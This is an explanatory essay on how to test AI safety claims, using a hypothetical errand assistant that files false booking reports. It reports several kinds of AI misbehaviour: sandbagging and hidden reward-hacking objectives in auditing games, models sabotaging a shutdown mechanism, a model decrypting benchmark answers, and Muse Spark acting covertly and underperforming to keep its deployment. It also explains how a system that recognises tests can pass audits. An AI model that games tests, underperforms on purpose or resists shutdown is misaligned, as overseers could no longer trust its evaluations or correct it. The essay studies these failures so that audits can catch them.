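For flaws that people can describe, the company can measure the auditor's detection rate. It makes copies of the assistant, trains a flaw into some of them and checks that the flaw is there. It gives the other copies some harmless training, so that the auditor can't identify the flawed ones just from signs of retraining. The auditor then examines all the copies without knowing which are flawed or how many. If the auditor flags 12 of 20 flawed copies and 3 of 20 sound ones, the estimated detection rate is 60% and the false alarm rate is 15%. With only 20 flawed copies, the estimated detection rate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from about 39% to 78%.

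Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested whether an AI auditor could find flaws they had planted in models that predict how stroke patients will fare. They trained eight models on trial data and made 24 flawed copies. In some, they lowered the predicted risk for one group of patients, and in others they reversed the effect of a known risk factor or added an implausible jump in risk. They mixed these with the eight clean models and had GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, audit each one three times. It had access only to the models' predictions, and nobody told it that any model contained a planted flaw.

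GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the evidence amounts to 24 separate tests rather than 72, and the confidence interval is 80% to 99%. For the same reason, a company can't make up for a weak audit by repeating it if it misses the same flaws each time.

GPT-6 Astra also reported more than ten other checkable problems per run. Of all 1,089 checkable reports, 60% failed a check that Liu and Yang had fixed in advance. Most of these reports described real but small irregularities, although 15% of all checkable reports described something that was not in the model. Anyone who rejected a model over any reported problem would probably have rejected most of the clean models. Liu and Yang also wrote a script that found all 24 flaws, but they knew which kinds to look for when they wrote it.

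### Auditing games

In an auditing game, investigators look for a flaw that somebody has deliberately planted in a model. In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues published a game that several later ones built on. They trained a language model to pursue reward hacking as a hidden objective and to conceal this when questioned. Teams of people who did not know the objective then investigated the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. The result is encouraging, but it comes from four attempts at a single flaw. The game also included no models without a planted flaw, so it did not test whether teams would raise false alarms.

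People can't play the same game again once they know the answer, so researchers have begun to use AI investigators. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, describes one that solved the Marks game in 13% of runs. It tended to stick to an early hypothesis. When its developers ran many copies and pooled the findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

Sheshadri and colleagues then made 56 models for AI investigators to audit. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. To plant a behaviour, the researchers trained a model either on conversations that demonstrated it or on documents that described it. They also trained the models, in two ways, not to confess. In each run, the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model at length and then made ten guesses about its hidden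 behaviour. The run counted as a success if any guess was right.

The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best additional tool, which used another model to write many varied openings for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Some tools lowered the success rate. It fell to 22.3% with one that altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest, partly because the altered models often admitted to faults they did not have and the investigator followed up these false leads.

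How the researchers planted the behaviour mattered about as much as the tools. Averaged across tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest kind of model to audit and 22.2% for the hardest. If the company's audit had a detection rate of 22.2%, with the same prior and false alarm rate as before, a pass would lower the chance of a flaw from 10% to 8.3%. A detection rate of 51.3% would lower it to 5.4%.

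Those detection rates are probably higher than a real audit would achieve, because an investigator gets ten guesses and knows there is something to find. On the other hand, Claude Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a stronger investigator might do better. The benchmark can't measure a false alarm rate, since all 56 models have a planted behaviour.

The UK AI Security Institute ran a game that did include benign models, and the auditors lost. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how the auditors looked for sandbagging, in which a model hides how capable it is. One team prepared five models. Two did worse on some tests than they could have, and three were benign. To mislead the auditors, the team also gave some of the models, including two of the benign ones, harmless oddities such as overusing double negatives.

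The auditors spent 160 person-hours on the models and classified one of the five correctly. They put the probability that each benign model was sandbagging above 90%. They wrote that they were confident only one model should be deployed, and that model was a sandbagger. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly. Training a model on a single correct answer to a test restored the full performance of both sandbaggers (one of them only after the game, because the auditors had run out of time). But the same training sometimes improved the benign models, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

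Taylor and colleagues warn that their sample is too small to estimate detection rates. Still, the game shows why such a test should include models that are not sandbagging. If all five models had been sandbaggers, the auditors would have seemed good at detecting sandbagging just because they suspected nearly every model.

Anthropic also included two benign models in a blind game that tested a light version of its own pre-release audit. It had trained the other three models to commit sabotage, such as deleting data, when Anthropic's staff used them. Because Anthropic had not trained them to hide the sabotage, the game tested only whether the audit works in easy cases.

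### From planted flaws to natural ones

An audit that finds 60% of planted flaws may find a larger or smaller share of the flaws that arise by accident in training. Sheshadri and colleagues think their planted behaviours may be easier to find, because a short round of training on one behaviour leaves a small, recognisable change inside the model. A fault that develops over the whole of training could be more diffuse. Taylor and colleagues give a reason why planted flaws might instead be harder to find. The sandbagging models in their study were trained directly to underperform, so they did not need to reason about it. A model that sandbagged for its own reasons might reveal this in its written reasoning, although it might also adapt when auditors tried to catch it.

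*AuditBench* shows that detection depends on how researchers plant a flaw, and *How to train your model organism* (2026) identifies one likely reason. A model organism is a model that researchers have given a known flaw to study it. Here the models had biases about gender or race in clinical questions, and an AI auditor tried to identify each bias. The auditor did much better when a model's output described its bias (correlation 0.79). A company could therefore raise its measured detection rate by planting flaws in models whose output describes them, without improving its audit.

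The errand company can reduce the problem by planting false reports in several ways, such as with examples of false reports, with documents that describe the habit, and with rewards from raters who cannot see the booking records. The last method is probably closest to how a natural flaw would arise. The company should publish the detection rate for each method, because an average across methods would depend on how many copies it made with each one.

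The company can also use natural flaws that it has already found. Suppose an old version of the assistant made false reports when customers asked for twelve errands at once, and the company discovered this only from complaints. It could give that version to an auditor who has not heard about the complaints. This would test the audit on a flaw that nobody planted, but flaws that somebody has already noticed are probably easier to find than those that remain.

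A detection rate from planted flaws is most useful when it is low. An audit deserves little trust if it misses most planted false reports, even though the company knows exactly what it planted. If the audit finds nearly all of them, the company can say that it would probably have caught similar flaws, but it can't quantify the chance of catching a flaw that resembles none of them.

### Stress-testing the assumptions

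Another approach is to attack the reasoning behind a safety claim. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plans for testing such arguments. In an alignment stress test, a team picks out a property that the argument for a safety method depends on, then tries to find a case where the property does not hold, including under the worst conditions the team can devise. A counterexample shows that the method has a weakness.

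Shah and colleagues give the example of assuming that training a model on human ratings will make it honest. This assumption covers every situation because it isn't limited to particular uses of the model, so the team can choose the situation most likely to make the model lie.

The errand company's argument relies on the grader catching 78% of false reports. A stress-testing team could write false reports in any form a customer might receive. It might put one false line in a summary of twelve errands, or write in Portuguese. If the grader caught only 20% of the false lines in long summaries, the company could no longer use 78% for every kind of reply. The claim of fewer than 1 false report in 10,000 replies could still be true, depending on how often the assistant sends customers long summaries and how many of those contain a false line.

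The team might find no counterexample because it never tried the right attack. Shah and colleagues say that stress tests are better at establishing weaknesses than at guaranteeing safety. They suggest giving the team unrealistic advantages, so that it is stronger than anything the system will face in use. In tests of misuse, for example, the team could know all the safeguards in detail. They also advise keeping the team separate from the people who built the safeguards, because the two groups may otherwise share the same blind spots. These advantages make a pass stronger evidence of safety, but they make a failure harder to interpret, because the attack might not be possible for anyone outside the company.

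If a capable and motivated team finds nothing, Shah and colleagues count that as some evidence that the method is robust. To find out how strong that evidence is, the company could secretly weaken one safeguard and see whether the team notices. If it doesn't, its failure to find problems in the other safeguards is little reason to trust them.

### Testing claims that a system is unsafe

Evidence that a system is dangerous needs the same scrutiny. Suppose a newspaper reports that the errand assistant deceives customers on purpose, and cites an audit in which the assistant made false reports on 10 of 200 errands. The result is consistent with that claim, but an assistant that misread the booking pages could have produced it too. The audit was a reasonable test of whether the assistant makes false reports, but a poor test of whether it intends to deceive.

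In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue that many studies of deception, scheming and similar behaviour in AI make claims that are too strong for their evidence. They distinguish claims about what a model does, what effects its behaviour has and why it behaves that way. "The assistant made false reports on 5% of the errands" is a claim about behaviour. "Customers missed appointments because of the false reports" is a claim about effects, and would need evidence from customers. "It makes false reports because training rewarded cheerful replies" is a claim about causes. To test it, somebody would have to change the rewards and see whether the false reports decreased. Gupta and colleagues say readers often take a word like "deception" as a claim about causes even when the study shows only behaviour.

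In one example, some models sabotaged a mechanism meant to shut them down, and the researchers described this as self-preservation. Other investigators traced much of the behaviour to ambiguous instructions and the models' incentive to finish the task. The sabotage was real and could still be dangerous, but ambiguous instructions need a different remedy from self-preservation.

Gupta and colleagues also tested two probes that other researchers had trained to detect deception. Probes are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The test used only honest text, such as sarcasm, a game of giving wrong answers, and an actor rehearsing a deceptive line, and the probes often flagged it as deceptive. An alarm from such a probe is little evidence of deception unless its users know how often it flags honest text of the same kind. If the prior probability of a flaw is 10% and the detection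 rate is 90%, an alarm raises the probability to 67% when the false alarm rate is 5%, but only to 25% when it is 30%.

The choice of judge model can change a test's result. When Gupta and colleagues had different models rescore the same answers from studies of emergent misalignment, the rate of misaligned answers ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. The rate also depended on whether a score exactly at the threshold counted as misaligned. Two studies that report rates of 10% and 5% with different judges may therefore have found the same level of misalignment.

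Emergent misalignment studies also need to separate the effect of harmful training data from the effect of unusual data. Gupta and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on unpopular but harmless tastes in art and similar matters, and 5.88% of its coherent answers then counted as misaligned. Training on toilet humour and related subjects gave 4.52%. Schreiber and Goldstein compared insecure code with secure code, which controls for training on code but not for training on unusual data. To show that malice in the data matters, researchers should add a comparison with unusual but harmless data. They can't simply subtract the 5.88% from other studies' rates, because the models, questions and judges differ.

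For the newspaper's claim about the errand assistant, these control conditions would help.

| Control condition | What the result would show |
|---|---|
| The same errands, but every booking succeeds | Any replies flagged as false are false alarms |
| The booking page states in large letters that the booking failed | If false reports continue, misread pages are not the whole explanation |
| The instructions ask the assistant to list every unfinished errand | If false reports continue, unclear instructions are not the whole explanation |
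| A copy of the assistant trained without the raters' rewards | If it makes as many false reports, those rewards are probably not the cause |
| A second judge and several people score the same replies | If they agree, the result does not depend on one judge |

If all five results went against the assistant, they would rule out the simplest other explanations. The auditor could say that the assistant makes false reports even when it has clear evidence of failure and clear instructions to admit it, but the results would not prove that it intends to deceive anyone.

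One objection is that demanding such controls is dangerous when the possible harm is large. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that calls for more evidence delayed regulation of tobacco and fossil fuels long after the damage was apparent. They reply that weak evidence can justify monitoring, further investigation and outside evaluation, provided nobody describes it as settled. This seems right, and some cases call for stronger measures. If an audit suggests a 25% chance that the assistant falsely tells customers it has renewed their prescriptions, the company should switch off prescription renewals that day. It can run the control conditions afterwards, and until then it should not claim that the assistant lies on purpose.

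## What a run of tests without failures shows about rare failures

Suppose the errand assistant gives 30,000 replies to trial customers, and the company finds no false reports. The true rate may still be above zero, because an assistant that makes one false report in a million replies would usually have the same clean record. But a clean record is evidence against high rates, and a short calculation shows how high a rate must be to make such a record unlikely.

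### The rule of three

If the assistant makes a false report with probability p in each reply, its chance of giving n honest replies in a row is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that would still leave a 5% chance of a clean record is the p that satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and 3/n is the 95% upper bound on the rate. If the true rate were higher than that, fewer than 5% of runs of n tests would have no failures. The probability that the rate is below 3/n also depends on the prior, so it need not be 95%.

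To support the example claim of fewer than 1 false report in 10,000 replies, the company needs about 30,000 replies with none flagged, assuming the grader catches every false report. If the grader catches only half, it flags them at half their true rate, and the company needs about 60,000 replies with none flagged.

| Limit on the rate | Clean replies if the grader catches all | If it catches 78% | If it catches half |
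|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3,800 | 6,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 38,000 | 60,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 3.8 million | 6 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 3.8 billion | 6 billion |

A single false report among the 30,000 replies raises the bound to about 1.6 in 10,000. The company could have planned a test of 47,000 replies that allows one failure, which would support the same limit as 30,000 replies with none. It should not start with 30,000, find a failure and then add another 17,000, because an assistant exactly at the limit would pass that two-stage test 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

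Requiring a test with no failures can also reject an assistant that satisfies the claim. An assistant with a true rate of 0.5 false reports in 10,000 replies satisfies it, but has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 replies without a false report. This is a reason to prefer a larger sample with some failures allowed, like the million replies the company will draw after release.

Even a low bound on the failure rate allows many failures once a system is widely used. After 100,000 replies without a failure, the bound is 3 in 100,000, which still allows 30,000 false reports in a billion replies. Customers may tolerate that many mistaken bookings, but nobody would accept 30,000 sets of working instructions for a nerve agent. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that behaviour too unlikely to appear in testing can become prominent after release simply because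 the model produces so many more replies, even if the model and its users stay the same.

### What breaks the calculation

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the 30,000 replies come from 600 conversations of 50 replies each. An assistant that misreads a page early in a conversation may repeat the mistake, so false reports will tend to cluster. If the correlation between replies in the same conversation is 0.1, a standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + 49 × 0.1, or 5.9. The 30,000 replies then count as about 5,100 independent ones, and the bound rises to roughly 6 in 10,000.

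The correlation is hard to estimate. *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark of the risks from AI agents that do office work, derives its test cases from 76 tasks. It calculates confidence intervals by drawing 76 tasks at random 5,000 times, with repeats allowed, and keeping all the cases from each task together. This works well when there are some failures, but when there are none, every redrawn sample also has none and the interval shrinks to zero. The company would have to estimate the correlation from an older version of the assistant that did make false reports. If it can't, it can count conversations instead of replies and claim only that fewer than 1 conversation in 200 contains a false report.

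The trials also have to be representative. Suppose 27,000 of the 30,000 replies concern bookings and 3,000 concern repairs, but customers will use the assistant equally for both. All the false reports could be about repairs, and with no failures in only 3,000 repair replies, the rate for repairs could be as high as 1 in 1,000. Since repairs will make up half of all requests, the upper bound on the overall rate is then 5 in 10,000 rather than 1 in 10,000. The company can correct for this if it knows how customers will divide their requests, or avoid it by sampling requests at random from the trial.

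The company cannot reweight for differences it has not noticed, and small ones can matter. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get past any safeguards. The estimated chance that Phi-4, a small open model, would give a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobia was about 1 in a million, but it was 19% for the worst of that question's 25 rewordings. Rewording an ordinary errand may have a smaller effect than rewording a harmful request, but the company should still test each errand in several wordings.

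Users who search for failures pose a different problem, because they can repeat a request until the model answers harmfully. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five open models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer to each request, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Some of these may be the judge's mistakes, since a judge that wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 safe answers would flag at least one in a set of 10,000 about 63% of the time. But the same judge found harmful answers to only 17.9% of the requests for another model, Olmo-3-7B, so its mistakes cannot explain most of Llama's 74%.

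No correction can turn the rate of false reports in ordinary use into the rate for people who try to provoke them. The company can at least report separately how many testers tried to do so, for how long, and how often they succeeded.

Finally, the system may change during the test. If the company updates the assistant after 20,000 clean replies and then collects another 10,000 clean replies, it is safest to count only the later 10,000, which gives a bound of 3 in 10,000. The earlier replies still provide some evidence if the update was small, but using them requires a further assumption about how the two versions compare.

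### Why testing cannot establish extremely low rates

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) examines requirements such as the aviation target of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. It discusses what a tester can conclude from a much shorter period without failures, even if the test is perfectly representative.

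They assumed that failures occur at a constant average rate and started from a prior that treats every rate as equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, the probability of getting through another s hours is then

t / (t + s)

When s equals t, this probability is one half, so however long the test has lasted, the tester has only an even chance of seeing another period of the same length without a failure. By the same formula, an assistant that has given 30,000 replies without a failure has a 50% chance of giving another 30,000 without one, and about a 3% chance of giving another million without one.

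Littlewood and Strigini admit that this prior is unrealistic, since engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. They therefore worked out what an engineer would have to believe before a test to reach a given conclusion after it. In one of their examples, the engineer wants to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that the system has an even chance of running for a million hours. The engineer must already have believed before the test that the chance was 46%, so nearly all the confidence came from the prior.

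An engineer could base a strong prior on earlier products. If n products made by the same method have all met the requirement, and the engineer started with no opinion of the method, the probability that the next one will meet it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight successes, that probability is only 90%. The calculation also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are. The same problem arises for a new language model whose training differs from its predecessor's.

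Finding and repairing faults has diminishing returns. In one reported case, testers increased the total testing time almost twelvefold, but the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so each later repair removes a rarer fault and improves the system less.

The lowest failure rate that anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much evidence people can collect. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, deny that they set a fixed limit of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 in this work, though people have often cited it as doing so. Cheaper computers have made much longer simulated tests possible, but with more trials, the conclusion depends more on whether the simulation and the checker can be trusted. The errand company might afford three million simulated replies, but it would learn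 nothing from them about a kind of false report that its grader always misses.

The argument is a serious obstacle to any claim that a model will almost never help with a catastrophe, though not to the example claim, because 30,000 replies are easy to collect. For such rare failures, Littlewood and Strigini recommend designing the surrounding system so that nobody has to rely on an extremely low failure rate in complex software. In the errand app, a simple separate program could hold back any booking report that lacks the restaurant's confirmation number. People could test that program far more thoroughly than they could test the assistant.

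### Conservative Bayesian inference

When the conclusion depends so much on the prior, an assessor should not put more into the prior than the evidence supports. A full prior gives a probability to every possible failure rate, and few assessors can justify them all. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few beliefs, considers every prior that agrees with them, and reports the result from the least favourable one.

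Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply this to self-driving cars. The assessor states a probability θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε, which is stricter than the limit p that the assessor wants to establish. They prove that, when a test finds no failures, the least favourable prior puts probability θ on the rate ε and all the rest just above p. This makes the good systems as bad as the stated belief allows, and the bad ones as hard as possible to tell from good ones. After n trials without failure, the probability that the system meets the limit is at least

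θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

Suppose the errand company is 90% sure before the test that its assistant makes no more than 1 false report in 100,000 replies, and it wants to be 95% sure that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. With θ = 0.9, the formula requires about 8,300 replies without a false report, far fewer than the 30,000 under the rule of three. If the company starts out only 50% sure, it needs about 33,000, and if it starts out 10% sure, about 57,000.

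The saving therefore comes entirely from the company's initial confidence, which needs its own evidence. That evidence could be a record of how often earlier assistants that looked equally good before release turned out to meet the goal. A good score on errands used in training would not justify 90%. No amount of testing without failures can support a limit stricter than ε, because the assessor has stated no belief about rates below it.

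A failure during the test greatly increases the amount of testing this method requires. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, a fleet of cars with one fatal accident would need 3.88 billion miles to establish a certain limit, compared with 1.15 billion under a prior that treats all rates as equally likely. The least favourable prior also depends on the question being assessed, so a prior that is cautious for one question may be too optimistic for another. Salako (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, had to derive a separate result for the probability that software will run without failure in future.

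The formula also assumes independent trials. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, drop that assumption and use the same limit of 1 in 10,000. Their assessor starts 75% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000, but suspects that failures may come in clusters. Tests without failures at first raise the assessor's confidence that the system meets the limit. After enough of them, more such tests lower it, because a very long run without failures starts to seem more likely to come from easy tests or a checker that misses failures than from a reliable system.

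An assessor can sometimes be more confident after seeing a few failures than after seeing none, because isolated failures show that the checker can detect them and that one failure does not lead to a long series. An errand company with a suspiciously long clean record could get similar reassurance by rechecking its grader on reports it knows are false.

Conservative Bayesian inference can also quantify how much evidence from before an update still counts. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the old version of a car has driven 69 million miles without a fatal accident, just enough to establish the limit. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further testing. At 99% certainty it needs another 19 million miles, and at 80% it needs 170 million. The old miles can't rule out the worst case, in which the old version was almost perfect and the update made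 it worse. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) finds that earlier evidence helps modestly when a vehicle moves to new conditions. With 200 failure-free trials in the new conditions, confidence was 84.4% without earlier evidence and about 89.9% with 1,000 failure-free trials from the old conditions.

### Extrapolating from the queries most likely to fail

All the methods so far count failures, so a query (a request to the model) that came close to producing one counts the same as a harmless query. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study from Anthropic, make use of the near misses. They forecast the behaviour of a model across many queries from a much smaller sample:

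1. Draw a sample of queries, say 1,000, from the same population that the model will meet after release.
2. Estimate the elicitation probability of each query, which is the chance that the model shows the harmful behaviour when it receives that query. A tester can run the query many times, or calculate the probability of one particular harmful answer directly from the model.
3. Convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
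4. Take the ten highest scores. Match each with the share of queries that scored at least as high, which is 1 in 1,000 for the highest and 1 in 100 for the tenth. Fit a straight line to the scores and the logarithms of these shares.
5. Extend the line to a share of 1 in 100,000 and convert the score there back into a probability. This is the forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in large samples. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the pattern in which these scores form a straight line.

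Suppose the highest failure probability among 1,000 queries is 10 to the power of −3 and the tenth-highest is 10 to the power of −4. Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent falls by a quarter, from 4 to 3, between the top 1 in 100 queries and the top 1 in 1,000. If the pattern continues, each further tenfold increase in queries reduces it by another quarter, to 2.25 for 10,000 queries and about 1.69 for 100,000. The forecast failure rate for the worst of 100,000 queries is then about 2%. A tester who ran each of the 1,000 queries only once would almost certainly have seen no failures.

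Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. A model wrote up to 100,000 requests for each. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast the probability for the worst request among 10,000 to 90,000. Across all settings, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. This rose to 86% when they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000.

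Fitting a line to the top ten scores was typically wrong by a factor of about 50 over all settings. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was typically wrong by a factor of about 250. Underestimates are the more serious error for a safety claim, and the bell curve underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line.

The researchers also tested whether different developer instructions would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose power-seeking or similar actions in multiple-choice questions. The forecast probability was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. On questions where no instruction in the small sample had made the bad choice the more likely one, the average errors rose to 0.14 and 0.18 respectively. The forecast's advantage was smaller in these cases, where developers most need it.

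A third test used forecasts to predict which of two models would find more effective attacks for the same cost. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, reports that the forecasts were right 79% of the time when the choice was important. Across all cases, they were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the model that won more often.

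The main tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, although a model can word the same instructions in many ways. In a smaller test with repeated sampling, the method predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time, and it was right in 75% of cases. None of the tests extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, and all drew the small and large samples from the same population. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at larger scales, but they note that real attackers adapt to the model and that users find new uses for it. The forecast also depends on only ten queries, so one unusual query can change it considerably.

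Later work has reduced the number of answers needed to estimate these probabilities. Angell and colleagues create an unsafe copy of a model by altering its internal activity, and sample the copy's answers. If the copy gives a certain harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the original, each appearance counts as one-thousandth of a failure. They could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers, and their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method requires access to the model's weights (its numerical settings), so most outsiders could not use it on a commercial model. Angell and colleagues have tried it only on single questions to models that do not reason before answering.

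Angell and colleagues also forecast the worst case on unseen queries, with good results, but the test was easier than it sounds. They split 7,725 reworded requests at random, using 30% to make the forecast and 70% to check it, so most of the original requests probably had rewordings in both parts. The part used for checking was also little more than twice the size of the part used for forecasting. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) addresses the related task of precisely estimating the probability of individual rare events, and describes Jones and colleagues' approach as better suited to anticipating when failures will emerge at scale.

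### Why a successful extrapolation is a risky prediction

A run of 30,000 replies can severely test the limit of 1 failure in 10,000, but a run without failures is little evidence about much rarer ones. If 1 query in 100,000 makes a model fail, 1,000 random queries will produce no failures 99% of the time. A developer who predicts no failures on those 1,000 queries will almost certainly be right, whether or not the model is safe enough for release.

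Suppose the developer instead measures the elicitation probabilities of the 1,000 queries and forecasts that the worst of 100,000 will fail about 2% of the time, within a factor of ten (0.2% to 20%). The forecast is wrong if the worst query fails 0.1% or 60% of the time. It commits the developer to a range, as Meehl wanted, and it depends on an assumption about the most dangerous queries, which could easily be false. But the range is wide, and a correct forecast would be more impressive if it were narrower.

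A successful forecast corroborates the developer's account of how the danger grows with scale, but it supports a safety claim only if the predicted danger is below the limit in the claim. A correct forecast that the worst query will fail 2% of the time may be a good reason not to release the model. For a release of a billion queries, the developer also has to assume that the trend continues well beyond the largest sample anyone has checked.

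## Testing a system that can tell it is being tested

The methods for rare failures assume that test requests resemble the requests a system will get after release. Suppose the auditor's errands all involve invented restaurants whose websites have no customer reviews, and the errand assistant recognises such sites as tests. It could admit every failed booking in the audit and still make false reports to customers. Even 30,000 audit replies without a false report would then provide no evidence of how it treats customers.

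Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether or not the model says so. It can weaken test results as evidence of safety, because a flawed system that behaves well whenever it recognises a test will pass just as a sound one would. Suppose that of 1,000 assistants, 800 are sound, 100 make too many false reports everywhere, and 100 do so only outside tests. Even an audit that perfectly measured behaviour in tests would reject only the 100 that misbehave everywhere. Of the 900 it passed, 100 (11%) would be flawed. Testing those 900 on ten times as many errands of the same kind would not change that share.

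Awareness of being tested can also distort tests of a system's capabilities. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes Anthropic's concern that a model might sandbag, or deliberately underperform, on a test of dangerous capabilities. It might do this because humans instructed it to, or to improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces. The developer would then mistake a low score for a lack of ability. Awareness can raise scores too. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised the benchmark, which tests how well models find obscure information on the web, and decrypted its answers.

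### The indistinguishability argument

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, illustrates the problem with a simulated 10-by-10 grid in which an agent has to reach a goal without stepping into lava. In the tests, blue guardrails always surround the bridge over the lava. After deployment, the guardrails are there only half the time, but the lava is just as deadly. One agent avoids the lava whether or not there are guardrails. A second agent also tries to take as few steps as possible. It follows the safe path where it sees many guardrails and takes a risky shortcut where it doesn't. Santos-Grueiro ran each agent 100,000 times in both settings.

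| | Failures in tests | Failures after deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that always avoids lava | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Agent that is careful only near guardrails | 0.008% | 48.381% |

Both agents failed fewer than 1 in 10,000 tests, and the dangerous one did slightly better.

The general argument makes three assumptions. First, the evaluator sees a system's behaviour in only a limited set of situations. Second, some possible systems adjust their behaviour to a cue correlated with testing. Third, at least two possible systems behave identically in every situation the evaluator sees, but differently elsewhere. Therefore, no test confined to those situations can tell the two systems apart. The proof is short because the third assumption already contains most of the conclusion. Santos-Grueiro concludes only that a pass does not rule out a whole class of systems, some of which may be unsafe,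 and not that tests are useless.

A system can belong to this class without intending to deceive anyone. Santos-Grueiro also describes an agent that relies on guardrails to find its way and fails without them. The errand assistant that reports failure only when it sees an error message has the same kind of fault.

The easiest way to resist the argument is to deny its assumption that the evaluator sees only the tests. Once the errand company samples its million replies from conversations with real customers, the sample will reveal an assistant that behaves worse with customers, but this evidence comes after release. The evaluator can also try to remove the cue. If half the test layouts had no guardrails, the dangerous agent would have failed about half of its tests. This works only if the evaluator knows or guesses what the cue is.

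The third assumption is hard to deny, since it requires only that such systems are possible. But the evaluator can argue that training is very unlikely to produce one, which requires evidence from outside the audit. In the example with 1,000 assistants, the 11% depends on the guess that 100 of them misbehave only outside tests. If evidence about training lowered that guess to 1, about 0.1% of the assistants that passed would be flawed.

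Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how far behaviour in tests and in use can differ:

V ≤ √(2 × I(Z; R))

R is the setting, which is equally likely to be test or use, and Z is everything the system observes. V is the largest difference the setting can make to the probability of any kind of behaviour. I(Z; R) measures how much the observations reveal about the setting, and is zero if they reveal nothing. Suppose the assistant's only cue points to the right setting 60% of the time. Under the formula, its rate of false reports could then differ between tests and use by up to about 20 percentage points. The formula guarantees a difference of at most 1 in 10,000 only if the cue is right no more than 50.005% of the time. An assistant with a better cue might still behave the same in both settings.

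To show that a language model can have such a switch, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B to output a "refuse" label when its instructions announced an evaluation and a "comply" label when they announced deployment. On new requests, the model gave the right label every time. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the announcements, it gave the right label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases. He takes this as a sign that good behaviour under a standard announcement reveals little about the model. But the model had mostly stopped following the output format. Two thirds of these outputs contained no valid label, and the model never output "comply" when the announcement was meant to signal a test. Like *Sleeper Agents*, the experiment shows that fine-tuning can create a switch that depends on a cue, but not how often training creates one by accident.

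### Noticing a test and acting on it

A model may recognise a test and still behave as it would anywhere else. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, calls this evaluation invariance. Anthropic asks for it in its principles for Claude, which allow the model to say when it suspects a test but advise it to act as if the consequences may be real. If a model were invariant, its awareness of being tested would not weaken a test of its behaviour.

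A model can also recognise a test and misbehave anyway. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that of all the models it had examined, Meta's Muse Spark most often mentioned that it was being tested. In its reasoning, Muse Spark referred to Apollo by name and called the scenarios "classic alignment honeypots". It still took covert actions and deliberately underperformed to preserve its deployment.

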